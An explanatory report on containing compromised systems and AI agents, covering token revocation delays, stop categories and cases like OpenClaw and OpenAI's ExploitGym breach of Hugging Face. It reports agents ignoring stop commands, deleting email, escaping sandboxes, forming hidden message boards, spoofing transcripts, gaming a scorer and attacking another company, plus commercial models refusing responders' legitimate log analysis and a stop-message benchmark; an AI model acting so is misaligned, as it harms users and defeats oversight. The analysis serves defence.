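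An agent that signs in under its own identity, instead of an employee's, gets even less protection. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* states that the feature covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, requires the developer to opt in, and excludes managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud maintains for programs running there. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can mark an application as compromised, which revokes its access early if those conditions are met, and can use an access policy to block new sign-ins. A company needs to check beforehand that the feature covers its agents' tokens.

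Continuous evaluation can even lengthen residual access. Microsoft lets revocable tokens last up to 28 hours because a notice should cancel them if anything goes wrong. If a theft goes undetected, no notice goes out, and the thief has access for a day instead of an hour. ERNW found tokens this long-lived at only seven of the 33 services. It also found that setting any sign-in frequency in the access policy restores the limit of 60 to 90 minutes, which seems worth doing for any employee account that an agent uses.

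### How many actions a delay allows

An agent can do a great deal in a few minutes. Suppose Larkfield's support agent goes wrong at 10:00 and takes 30 actions a minute. Monitoring software raises the alarm at 10:04, the engineer and her manager decide to press the button at 10:14, and the cut is complete at 10:15. The number of actions is the rate multiplied by the total delay:

30 × (4 + 10 + 1) = 450

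The agent takes 300 of these actions during the decision and only 30 during the cut. Hardware that cut the agent off in milliseconds, as NVIDIA promises for Sentry, would therefore prevent at most 30 actions.

The forgotten ticket token is valid for another 60 minutes. At the agent's earlier pace of 30 actions a minute, that allows 1,800 further actions, four times as many as before the cut. The frozen agent can't take them, so they are possible only if someone else has a copy of the token, such as an attacker who has broken into the model supplier. That person might work more slowly than the agent, or much faster with a script. Each action could read another customer's ticket. If the shutdown script also missed the token's automatic renewal, the access could continue indefinitely.

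| Time the token works after the cut | Where the figure comes from | Further actions at 30 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Upper end of the usual range for SharePoint and Teams in ERNW's tests | 20 |
| 5 minutes | Slow revocations at Exchange in the same tests | 150 |
| 15 minutes | Microsoft's documented limit for most events | 450 |
| 60 minutes | Larkfield's ticket token | 1,800 |
| 90 minutes | Longest usual life of an ordinary Entra ID token | 2,700 |
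| 28 hours | Longest life of a revocable Entra ID token | 50,400 |

These counts compare delays and do not measure damage, since deleting a database counts as one action, just as a harmless search does. They do show that Larkfield should focus on revoking the ticket token. Adding one line to the script to do this could prevent 1,800 actions, while halving the decision time would prevent 150.

### Forgotten tokens, open sessions and scheduled jobs

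Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, also had a forgotten token in February 2026. It had let an AI model with permission to run commands sort incoming bug reports, so anyone who filed a report could try to hijack the model. A security researcher made the weakness public on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the automation and begun replacing its credentials.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff replacing credentials deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library from which programmers install Cline's command-line tool. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. Eight days later, someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of the tool, which remained current for about eight hours.

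The damage was small because the altered version only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent program, on users' machines. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of trusting a dashboard. Larkfield's engineer should do the same by trying the old email token from another computer.

Cached credentials cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Many office laptops store a form of the user's login so that people can work offline. If the security team isolates such a laptop and disables the account centrally, the laptop may still accept the old password because it can't reach the login system to check the account's status. Anyone with the laptop and the password can then read the files on it.

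Open sessions are connections or logins that a service has already accepted. Most databases check a password only when a program connects, so changing the agents' database password at 10:15 would not disconnect an agent that connected at 9:00. Someone has to end that session at the database. Similarly, web applications often give the browser their own cookie after a login and stop checking with the login system. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* lists the cookies and tokens that Okta can clear, and notes that each application manages those it issues itself.

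Helper agents may outlast the agent that started them. OpenClaw's documentation states that stopping an agent's run also cancels the helpers it started, and any helpers those started. Some runs that the program has recovered after an interruption are an exception. If such a run is already finishing when the stop arrives, its helpers keep running. Larkfield can freeze its two helpers along with the support agent only because all three run on a server it controls.

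Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook because nothing is running when the engineer checks. Cancelling the email token stops the agent from scheduling more messages, but the provider may still send those it has already accepted. Some schedulers run missed jobs as soon as the machine comes back. The only reliable check is to look at the queue in each outside service, so Larkfield's plan should list where those queues are.

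### Three ways to stop

The International Electrotechnical Commission's machinery standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

All three have equivalents for an agent, and the differences matter most when the agent is halfway through changing something. Suppose Larkfield later lets its support agent merge duplicate customer accounts. A dental practice has registered twice, so the agent has to move 200 appointments from the old account to the new one and then delete the old account. The button takes effect after the agent has moved 120 appointments.

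**Stopping at once.** The result depends on how the agent was making the change. Databases can group steps into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. If the merge is a single transaction, the database discards all 120 moves when the connection ends, leaving the practice's records unchanged. But agents often make each step as a separate request, so every move already made is final. Stopping then leaves the practice's appointments split between two accounts, and nothing in the database marks the job as unfinished. TechTarget suggests designing systems to roll back interrupted transactions with little loss, which is good advice for companies whose agents use transactions.

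**Stopping after a controlled finish.** At 30 actions a minute, the agent would need just under three minutes to move the last 80 appointments and delete the old account, or four minutes to reverse the first 120 moves. Delaying the cut for that long would leave Larkfield's records tidy, but it would also give a compromised agent up to 120 more actions, and the merge ends with a deletion. It would be safer to have ordinary code outside the agent do this work from a fixed list of steps. A controlled finish suits a routine fault better than a suspected attack.

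**Pausing with the state kept.** A frozen container keeps the agent's record of which appointments it has moved, so a person can finish or reverse the job later. But any open transaction also keeps its locks, which stop other programs from changing the same records. The dental practice might then be unable to change an appointment that the frozen agent has locked. A firewall that silently drops traffic can have the same effect, because with common default settings a database may take two hours or more to detect that the other end of an idle connection has gone.

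IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow Category 2 for emergency stops, because it leaves the machine powered, so the machine can move again. Similarly, a paused agent with valid credentials can act again once resumed, so a pause alone is not containment. Larkfield can keep the evidence without that risk if it blocks the server's traffic, ends the agents' sessions from the database side, and then freezes the containers. It will still have to repair the split appointments by hand.

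### Telling an agent to stop

An agent can keep running after its user tells it to stop, as Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, found in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

Willison (2026) reproduces a Meta AI director's posts about her agent and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that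 it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

The coverage appears to be based entirely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They are good evidence that the agent ignored her, but not of how much email she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted a huge chunk of her email, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

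According to Yue, the trouble began when her large inbox forced the program to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to fit the model's limits. Her instruction to wait for approval disappeared in the process. A token that allowed the agent to read email but not delete it would still have blocked deletion, however much the conversation was compacted.

Yue's explanation doesn't cover why her stop messages failed, but the next release of the software suggests a reason. OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that stop a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and began to accept punctuation after them. The program had probably been treating her messages as ordinary conversation for the model to read later. When a message matches the list, the program aborts the run, so the stop no longer depends on the model's response.

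The list in OpenClaw's current documentation also includes "stop don't do anything", so it covers nearly everything Yue tried. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my emails" may still go to the model as an ordinary message. A stop button in the app would be more dependable. Cutting off the agent's access at the email provider would be better still, because it would work even if the program had frozen.

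*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), from the South Korean university POSTECH, measures how often text alone can stop an agent. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, tests whether a website's owner with no access to a harmful agent or its model could halt the agent by putting a message on a page that it reads.

The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data. The researchers ran them on several models and four types of agent: an ordinary agent, one told to ignore stop messages, one that also looks at images, and one whose model had lost its safety training. They put the stop message on the second page each agent visited.

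Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach that page, so the researchers calculate the halt rate only from the rest. If 20 agents in 100 refuse early and another 40 stop as soon as they reach the message, the halt rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The researchers also gave one model, GPT-5.2, 250 legitimate tasks to test whether the messages would also stop harmless agents.

| Message on the page | Average halt rate for harmful agents | Legitimate tasks completed by GPT-5.2 |
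|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Message chosen by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised on a small model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages cover a wide range of results. The message from the automated search, which is designed to make the model conclude that its task is illegitimate, stopped 98% of image-reading agents that used Grok-4.3. Across all four messages, the average success rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. When the agent had instructions to ignore stop messages, the message from the automated search worked 16% of the time and the handwritten command 8%. Anyone who sets up an agent to do harm can quickly add such instructions.

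The effect on legitimate agents is just as discouraging, because a message that stops half the harmful agents and nearly all the useful ones is more like closing the website than blocking the harmful agents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the problem of stopping only the harmful agents is still unsolved.

Halt rates would probably be lower in real use, because the benchmark ensured that agents saw the message, while an agent on the open web might skip the page that contains it. The benchmark also included only one run of each test and only agents that browse websites. Newer models may respond differently, and better resistance to prompt injection could make this kind of switch less effective, because it relies on the same weakness.

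A website owner who is blocking traffic from someone else's agent may also find it worth trying a message on the page telling the agent to stop. A company that runs its own agents has no reason to depend on such a message, because it can stop the program, cut its network access and revoke its credentials however the model responds.

### Google's red button in June 2025

Cuts made outside the model also take time. The best public record of a real red button comes from a Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025, which did not involve an attack or an AI agent. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

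Google uses a system called Service Control to check whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's limits. On 29 May engineers added a new check, along with a red button to turn it off. The new code had a fault that appeared only when it processed a policy with blank fields. On 12 June such a policy was added, Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

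| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions were starting to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovered in us-central1, a large American region |

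Google had built this button in advance and found the cause quickly, but completing the rollout took another half hour. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google's rollout was worldwide and Larkfield has only one server to deal with. Still, nobody has timed Larkfield's cut, so the one minute allowed for it is a guess. If it took 30 minutes, an agent taking 30 actions a minute would take 900 actions in that time.

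Recovery in us-central1 took so long because copies of Service Control all requested data from the same database as they restarted, which overloaded it. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and increasing time before each new attempt, but Service Control didn't. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at a time and send some of the traffic to other databases.

The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, so they had no signal that anything was wrong. Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models for customers, was the last product to recover fully. It did so at 18:18 Pacific time, nearly seven hours after Google finished rolling out the button.

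## The cost of isolating too late

Google's red button took 40 minutes to take effect everywhere, and the price of the delay was downtime. When a system is compromised, the price is whatever the system or its attacker does in the meantime. The usual argument for isolating quickly makes three claims:

1. Harm grows for as long as a compromised system keeps its access.
2. Attackers and AI agents now move faster than people can confer.
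3. An early cut prevents most of the harm.

If all three are true, a company should isolate first and investigate afterwards. But each has important exceptions, and some of these exceptions call for preparations other than faster isolation.

### Harm that grows steadily and harm that comes at once

If a hostile ticket makes Larkfield's support agent email customers' details to a stranger, one customer at a time, halving the delay before isolation halves the harm. If the agent instead runs one database search for all customers and sends the results as a single attachment, the harm is complete within seconds, and pressing the button at 10:01 saves no more records than pressing it at 10:15.

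Deletion can be just as quick. In the spring of 2026 a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's data in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to press a button. Larkfield's monitoring takes four minutes to raise an alarm, so it would also be too late. The useful protections have to be in place beforehand: a database account that can't delete, a waiting period before deletions become final, and backups that the agent's credentials can't access.

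Large intrusions tend to fall between these extremes. The intruder makes no progress for hours, then finds a credential or takes over a machine, and the possible harm rises sharply. The best-documented example is the intrusion of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026, when people at both companies had several chances to cut the agents off.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents could all install software packages through one shared service, Artifactory, which could reach the internet to fetch them.

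In its technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI describes earlier trouble with that service. During training runs in May, agents that lacked a file they needed left notes in Artifactory asking other agents for it, and the notes grew into an unofficial message board. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI describes no containment step at that point.

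On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's entry points to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required.

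Stopping that run was the narrowest containment option available, and it had little downside because the run served no customers and OpenAI could have repeated it later. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce alarming traffic, which may have made this alert easier to dismiss. The responders apparently hadn't discovered the administrator rights, but they did know that agents meant to work alone were communicating and probing the network without authorisation, and that should have been enough reason to stop the run.

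Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough to contain the incident. The agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before, and those accounts would have remained after the run ended. OpenAI would also have had to find and delete the accounts and replace the credential that many research jobs shared.

### One service offline, then back to work

The agents kept their administrator rights for another week and used them to run their own commands on Artifactory. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity crashed it. Responders opened a security incident the next day and this time found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the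 incident. They also closed the flaw, restricted the requests agents could make to the service, and stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential.

This repaired Artifactory quickly and fairly thoroughly. Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July its agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. On the afternoon of 8 July, the agents started a new message board using a different method.

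The responders had cut off a service, but it was the agents that were compromised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had seen it eight days before the response. Rebuilding Artifactory happened to delete the messages, but the model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the first board was up, and it could build another board.

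OpenAI could have imposed broader restrictions on 5 July by keeping the evaluations stopped or removing the agents' access to Artifactory. It did both on 20 July. Acting earlier would have delayed research jobs that were not involved in the problem, so the reluctance is understandable, but the evaluations themselves could have waited a few more days with little harm.

### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents inferred that it might hold material about their test. On 10 July one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there and shared them on the message board. On Saturday 11 July the agents used a malicious dataset to extract secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and the intrusion spread from there. Most of the times below are OpenAI's, but the two for root and cluster access are from noze's *Hugging Face publishes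 the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Since the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A production server discloses its secrets | 11 July, 04:38 | – |
| Agents post the stolen credentials on their message board | 11 July, 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| Agents run their first command on a production server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| They gain full control ("root") of a machine | 11 July, 19:53 | 15 hours 15 minutes |
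| They gain administrator access to several clusters | 11 July, 22:43 | 18 hours 5 minutes |
| A large private test file reaches OpenAI's environment | 12 July, 17:28 | 36 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents download private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 44 hours 12 minutes |
| Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut network access | 13 July, 14:14 | 57 hours 36 minutes |

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's tools detected parts of the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, and nobody saw the whole attack while it was running. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the early probes each fell below the thresholds for escalation. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem he is describing, and Hugging Face's team reviewed it.

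Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the compromise was eventually discovered when a language model that sorts the company's security signals connected several of them. Staff then closed the route the malicious datasets had used, removed the intruder from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing credentials. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that no one was paged that quickly that weekend.

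The company then had to work out what the intruder had touched. Staff first submitted the attacker's commands to commercial AI models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own hardware. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

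It is unclear whether the refusals delayed the cut itself, but they did delay the analysis that revocation depends on, because the agents had scrambled much of the stolen data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. A company that stopped there would have left the other three quarters valid. Hugging Face reports that once it had a working model, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

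### Six more days at OpenAI

Hugging Face's cut protected Hugging Face. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and from 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. By then OpenAI knew that an autonomous agent had attacked Hugging Face, and it had records somewhere in the company of its own agents reaching the internet in May and taking over Artifactory in June. Nobody seems to have connected those records to the attack, so nobody considered cutting the agents off.

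The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, which was just after five in the morning in San Francisco. It concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's timeline shows what the agents did in between:

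- At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of the machine under Artifactory.
- By 16:35 they were creating privileged programs in the surrounding cluster.
- At 16:48 they created another Artifactory administrator account, which lasted until responders deleted it eight hours later.

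The delay made a clear difference here, because a stop within half an hour of the alert would have come before all four. OpenAI has since set that limit for its staff when they can't rule out a real problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the responders, who first had to find out which of many research jobs was responsible. Cutting off all research jobs from the outside world wouldn't have required knowing which one it was, but it would have stopped a lot of legitimate work because of one odd alert.

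Responders made that wider cut on 20 July. Early that day they ended six programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs, initially cut off outbound network access for every job in that research environment, and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

OpenAI learned only that day what else its agents had done. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because someone had used them in the attack.

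OpenAI widened the shutdown as it learned more. By 23 July, teams had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down, and the company had locked away the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference with the main research model and its derivatives, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic. An organisation that runs many copies of a model needs a list of them to be sure it has stopped them all.

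### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

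Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI on the broad course of events but differ on the agents' purpose. OpenAI's technical report emphasises agents looking for solutions to copy, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the right answers but believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's blog post gives a similar explanation. The difference would matter to a responder trying to predict the agents' next move, because agents looking only for answers should have stopped once they had them.

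The two accounts also differ on whether the agents' records are reliable. OpenAI states that the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use never changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful spoofing, in which an agent ran one command while appearing to run another. All the spoofing was small in scale, and the two accounts may refer to different records. Still, responders deciding what to cut off would be wise to trust logs from the network and outside services more than an agent's own transcript.

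The outside investigation doesn't help in assessing the containment decisions, because OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the company's response and ended on 13 July. Fortune (2026) says the period covered began on 7 July, while Wijk and colleagues say 26 June, but almost everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The only account of what responders knew on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July is therefore OpenAI's own. Much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, though the company is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

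Hugging Face's timeline is a separate source on the weekend of the breach, but it is not fully independent because, according to Forlini, OpenAI contributed to it.

### How much time people had

The attack on Hugging Face was slower than "machine speed" suggests, so people may have had a chance to intervene. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677 actions, or about five a minute. Larkfield's single support agent is much faster, at 30 a minute. Some actions are surely missing from the logs, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

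Measured times also depend on the starting point. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from the first foothold to full control of a machine at 4 hours 53 minutes. It took less than four hours counting from the first command that OpenAI confirms, and more than 15 counting from the first disclosure of secrets. The last figure matters most to responders, because stolen credentials need to be revoked even before the attacker has full control of a machine.

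By any of these measures, a few people on a phone call could have decided in time if they had known a decision was needed. The agents' advantage was the number of things they tried. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones. A person who fails that often usually gives up or gets noticed. The agents carried on through a weekend, when fewer people were watching. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

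Other intrusions leave less time to respond. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a case that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. An attacker broke into a public programming notebook, a web page for running code, and an AI agent apparently did the rest. It took two cloud credentials from the machine and copied out a database, all in under an hour. The agent spread its requests over 11 internet addresses, so blocking one would have achieved little. Revoking the two credentials early enough would probably have stopped it.

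An hour is enough to decide only if the alarm comes early and the responders don't have to look for someone with authority. If Larkfield's engineer gets the alarm after 40 minutes and spends 15 reaching her manager, she has five minutes left to isolate the system. These are also single cases, publicised because they were remarkable, so they show what can happen but not how fast a typical intrusion is.

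The claim that attackers outpace human discussion is therefore true of the nine-second deletion, borderline for Sysdig's case, and false for Hugging Face. It is also false for OpenAI on 19 July, because the agents took two hours and forty minutes after the alert to reach the 956 secrets. Faster automatic isolation would have helped at OpenAI, but so would a person with permission to stop the test and a single command to do it.

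### What an earlier cut would have saved

By the time Hugging Face acted on Monday, OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Acting earlier would clearly have prevented much of this. Isolating the affected servers on Saturday afternoon and revoking the credentials they had exposed would probably have kept the agents out of the clusters. Isolating the servers at midnight would have been too late for that but could still have protected the source code, which the agents downloaded a day later.

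The harm to customers was nevertheless small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets connected with the tests, and that nobody had tampered with the models and software it distributes. The agents' goals had a lot to do with this. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that every destructive command the agent sent to its cloud services had a setting that prevented it from taking effect. A ransomware gang with the same access for the same two days would not have been so careful, so the outcome is poor evidence that isolating late is tolerable.

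Midway through the attack, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face counted 3,892 actions that day, about half the 7,677 it had counted the day before. But the remaining agents had the credentials the others had stolen, and they went on to join Hugging Face's private network and download its source code. The stoppage slowed the attack but did not contain it while the stolen credentials still worked.

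The same thing happened at OpenAI on 19 July. Agents running on a different research model found key material earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. This would still have been possible if OpenAI had shut down only the model that started the trouble.

The events of 5 July are the strongest evidence against the claim that early isolation prevents most of the harm. OpenAI's responders acted within hours, six days before the breach at Hugging Face, but the breach still happened because the agents found a way around the repair. To work, early isolation has to cover the compromised part and stay in place until someone understands what went wrong.

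Waiting also meant that much more had to be isolated. On 27 June the responders could have stopped one test run and cleaned up one service. By 20 July OpenAI was cutting off a whole research environment, and five days later it stopped using the model entirely. It also had to rebuild a cluster and delay training its most advanced models. According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

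OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from this incident. Someone would also have had to decide to stop the run after being paged. On 27 June the responders let the activity continue even though they had two weeks' warning, had correctly diagnosed where it came from, and had an easy way to end it.

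## The cost of isolating too early

A company that isolated a system at every warning would do itself a lot of damage, even though the attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to act quickly. Isolating too early can stop a healthy system or disrupt more work than the attack would have. It can also destroy evidence in a machine's memory and alert an intruder who has other ways in.

Isolating too early means isolating before responders know enough, which may be long after the compromise began. When the Irish health service shut down its whole network in May 2021, the intruder had been inside for eight weeks, and staff still couldn't tell which systems were clean.

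### Stopping a healthy system

Suppose a fault in Larkfield's booking software makes 200 dental practices write in on the same morning. The support agent sends ten times its usual number of emails, the monitoring software raises an alarm, and the engineer presses the button, although nothing is wrong with the agent. The dentists lose support on the day they most need it, and the engineer's manager will probably want more proof next time. How often this happens depends on the rate of false alarms.

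Colonial Pipeline suffered a much larger loss. The company carries fuel to the southern and eastern United States. On 7 May 2021, its staff found a ransom note on their office systems. The pipeline's controls ran on a separate network and still worked. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told the Senate that staff halted the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching those controls (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). They stopped all 5,500 miles in about 15 minutes. Colonial began restarting on 12 May, and the investigators it hired found no sign that the intruders had reached the controls.

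Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reports that the incident affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply, raised petrol prices and caused shortages at filling stations. *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (Peters, 2021) describes disruption to millions of Americans. Nearly all of this harm came from the precautionary shutdown, and it is unusually easy to separate from the harm done by the attack itself. In the attack, Colonial lost the use of its office computers, and it paid for repairs and a ransom of several million dollars.

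Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision", according to the trade newsletter article *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*. Given what his staff knew at six that morning, he was probably right, because an intruder in control of a fuel pipeline could cause worse harm than queues. But most of the harm came from the length of the shutdown. A pause of a few hours while engineers checked the controls would have caused little trouble. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed penalties of almost $1 million against Colonial, partly because the company had not planned properly for restarting and running the pipeline by hand. The regulator thought this failure had contributed to the shutdown's national effects.

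### Co-op and Marks and Spencer

More often the compromise is real, and it is unclear whether isolating systems does more damage than the attack would have. In April 2025, intruders got into two British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and Co-op, eight days apart. Both times they impersonated someone with legitimate access, and both companies then shut down some of their own systems.

In *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of a hearing before the UK Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee, Co-op says it noticed an intrusion within minutes. The intruder posed as an employee, answered enough security questions to have an account reset, and began misusing it about an hour later, on Friday 25 April. Automatic defences restricted the account and alerted staff, who spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. By Sunday they had also restricted remote access, which stopped some employees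 from working at home.

The following week, on Thursday 1 May, software inside the network tried to contact a website belonging to the attackers. Co-op's defences blocked the attempt, but the company was watching 4,000 website contacts a minute, and Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, couldn't be sure that every hostile address was on the blocklist. His team took the expensive step of pausing all communication in that zone of the network. They then found that the intrusion had spread to several main controllers, kept communication paused for about a week, and rebuilt around 40 key systems. Service returned after about 14 days.

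The attackers failed to deploy ransomware, but they copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. Shops stayed open, and payments and online orders continued, because those systems were on other network segments. The depots went back to paper, which slowed deliveries. Co-op had to decide which shops to supply first, since some in the Highlands and islands have no competitor nearby. Its legal services business suffered more than most because staff logged in through the methods Elsey's team had locked, so it stopped taking new clients.

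Accounts differ on how far Co-op shut down. The attackers told the BBC that Co-op "yanked their own plug". Computer Weekly's *Pulling the plug* reports that Elsey stressed to the committee that it was not "pulling the plug", but this is the magazine's paraphrase and the phrase isn't in the transcript. Elsey did tell MPs that Co-op had paused communication in one zone. Dominic Kendal-Ward, Co-op's general counsel, described Elsey's action on Friday 2 May as "in effect to close down our systems". Both descriptions are fair, because the zone was only part of the network but much of the back office depended on it.

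M&S chairman Archie Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that intruders got into the company's systems on 17 April and that staff noticed them late in the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend. M&S then took systems down itself as a defence. More than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack, but its mixture of old and new technology made it hard to close one part without affecting others. Shops kept trading, but the online shop closed. By the hearing on 8 July, the online shop was running again, though not at full strength, and Norman expected work on background systems to continue into the autumn.

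| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders got in | 25 April | 17 April |
| Staff noticed | Within minutes of the first misuse | Two days later |
| What the company cut | Remote access, then all communication in one zone | Systems across the business, including online trading |
| What kept working | Shops, payments, online orders | Shops |
| Time to restore | About 14 days for most services | Weeks for online trading, months for background systems |
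| Company's estimate of lost profit | £107 million | £300 million before insurance and savings |

In a trading update, Co-op (2026) gave an unusually direct estimate of what isolation cost it, attributing £285 million of lost revenue and £107 million of lost profit to its "protective action" of restricting systems. The £107 million includes £21 million of one-off costs, some of which would probably have followed any intrusion. But the estimate covers only direct effects, and Co-op reports that some shoppers changed their habits during the disruption, which affected its food shops for the rest of the year.

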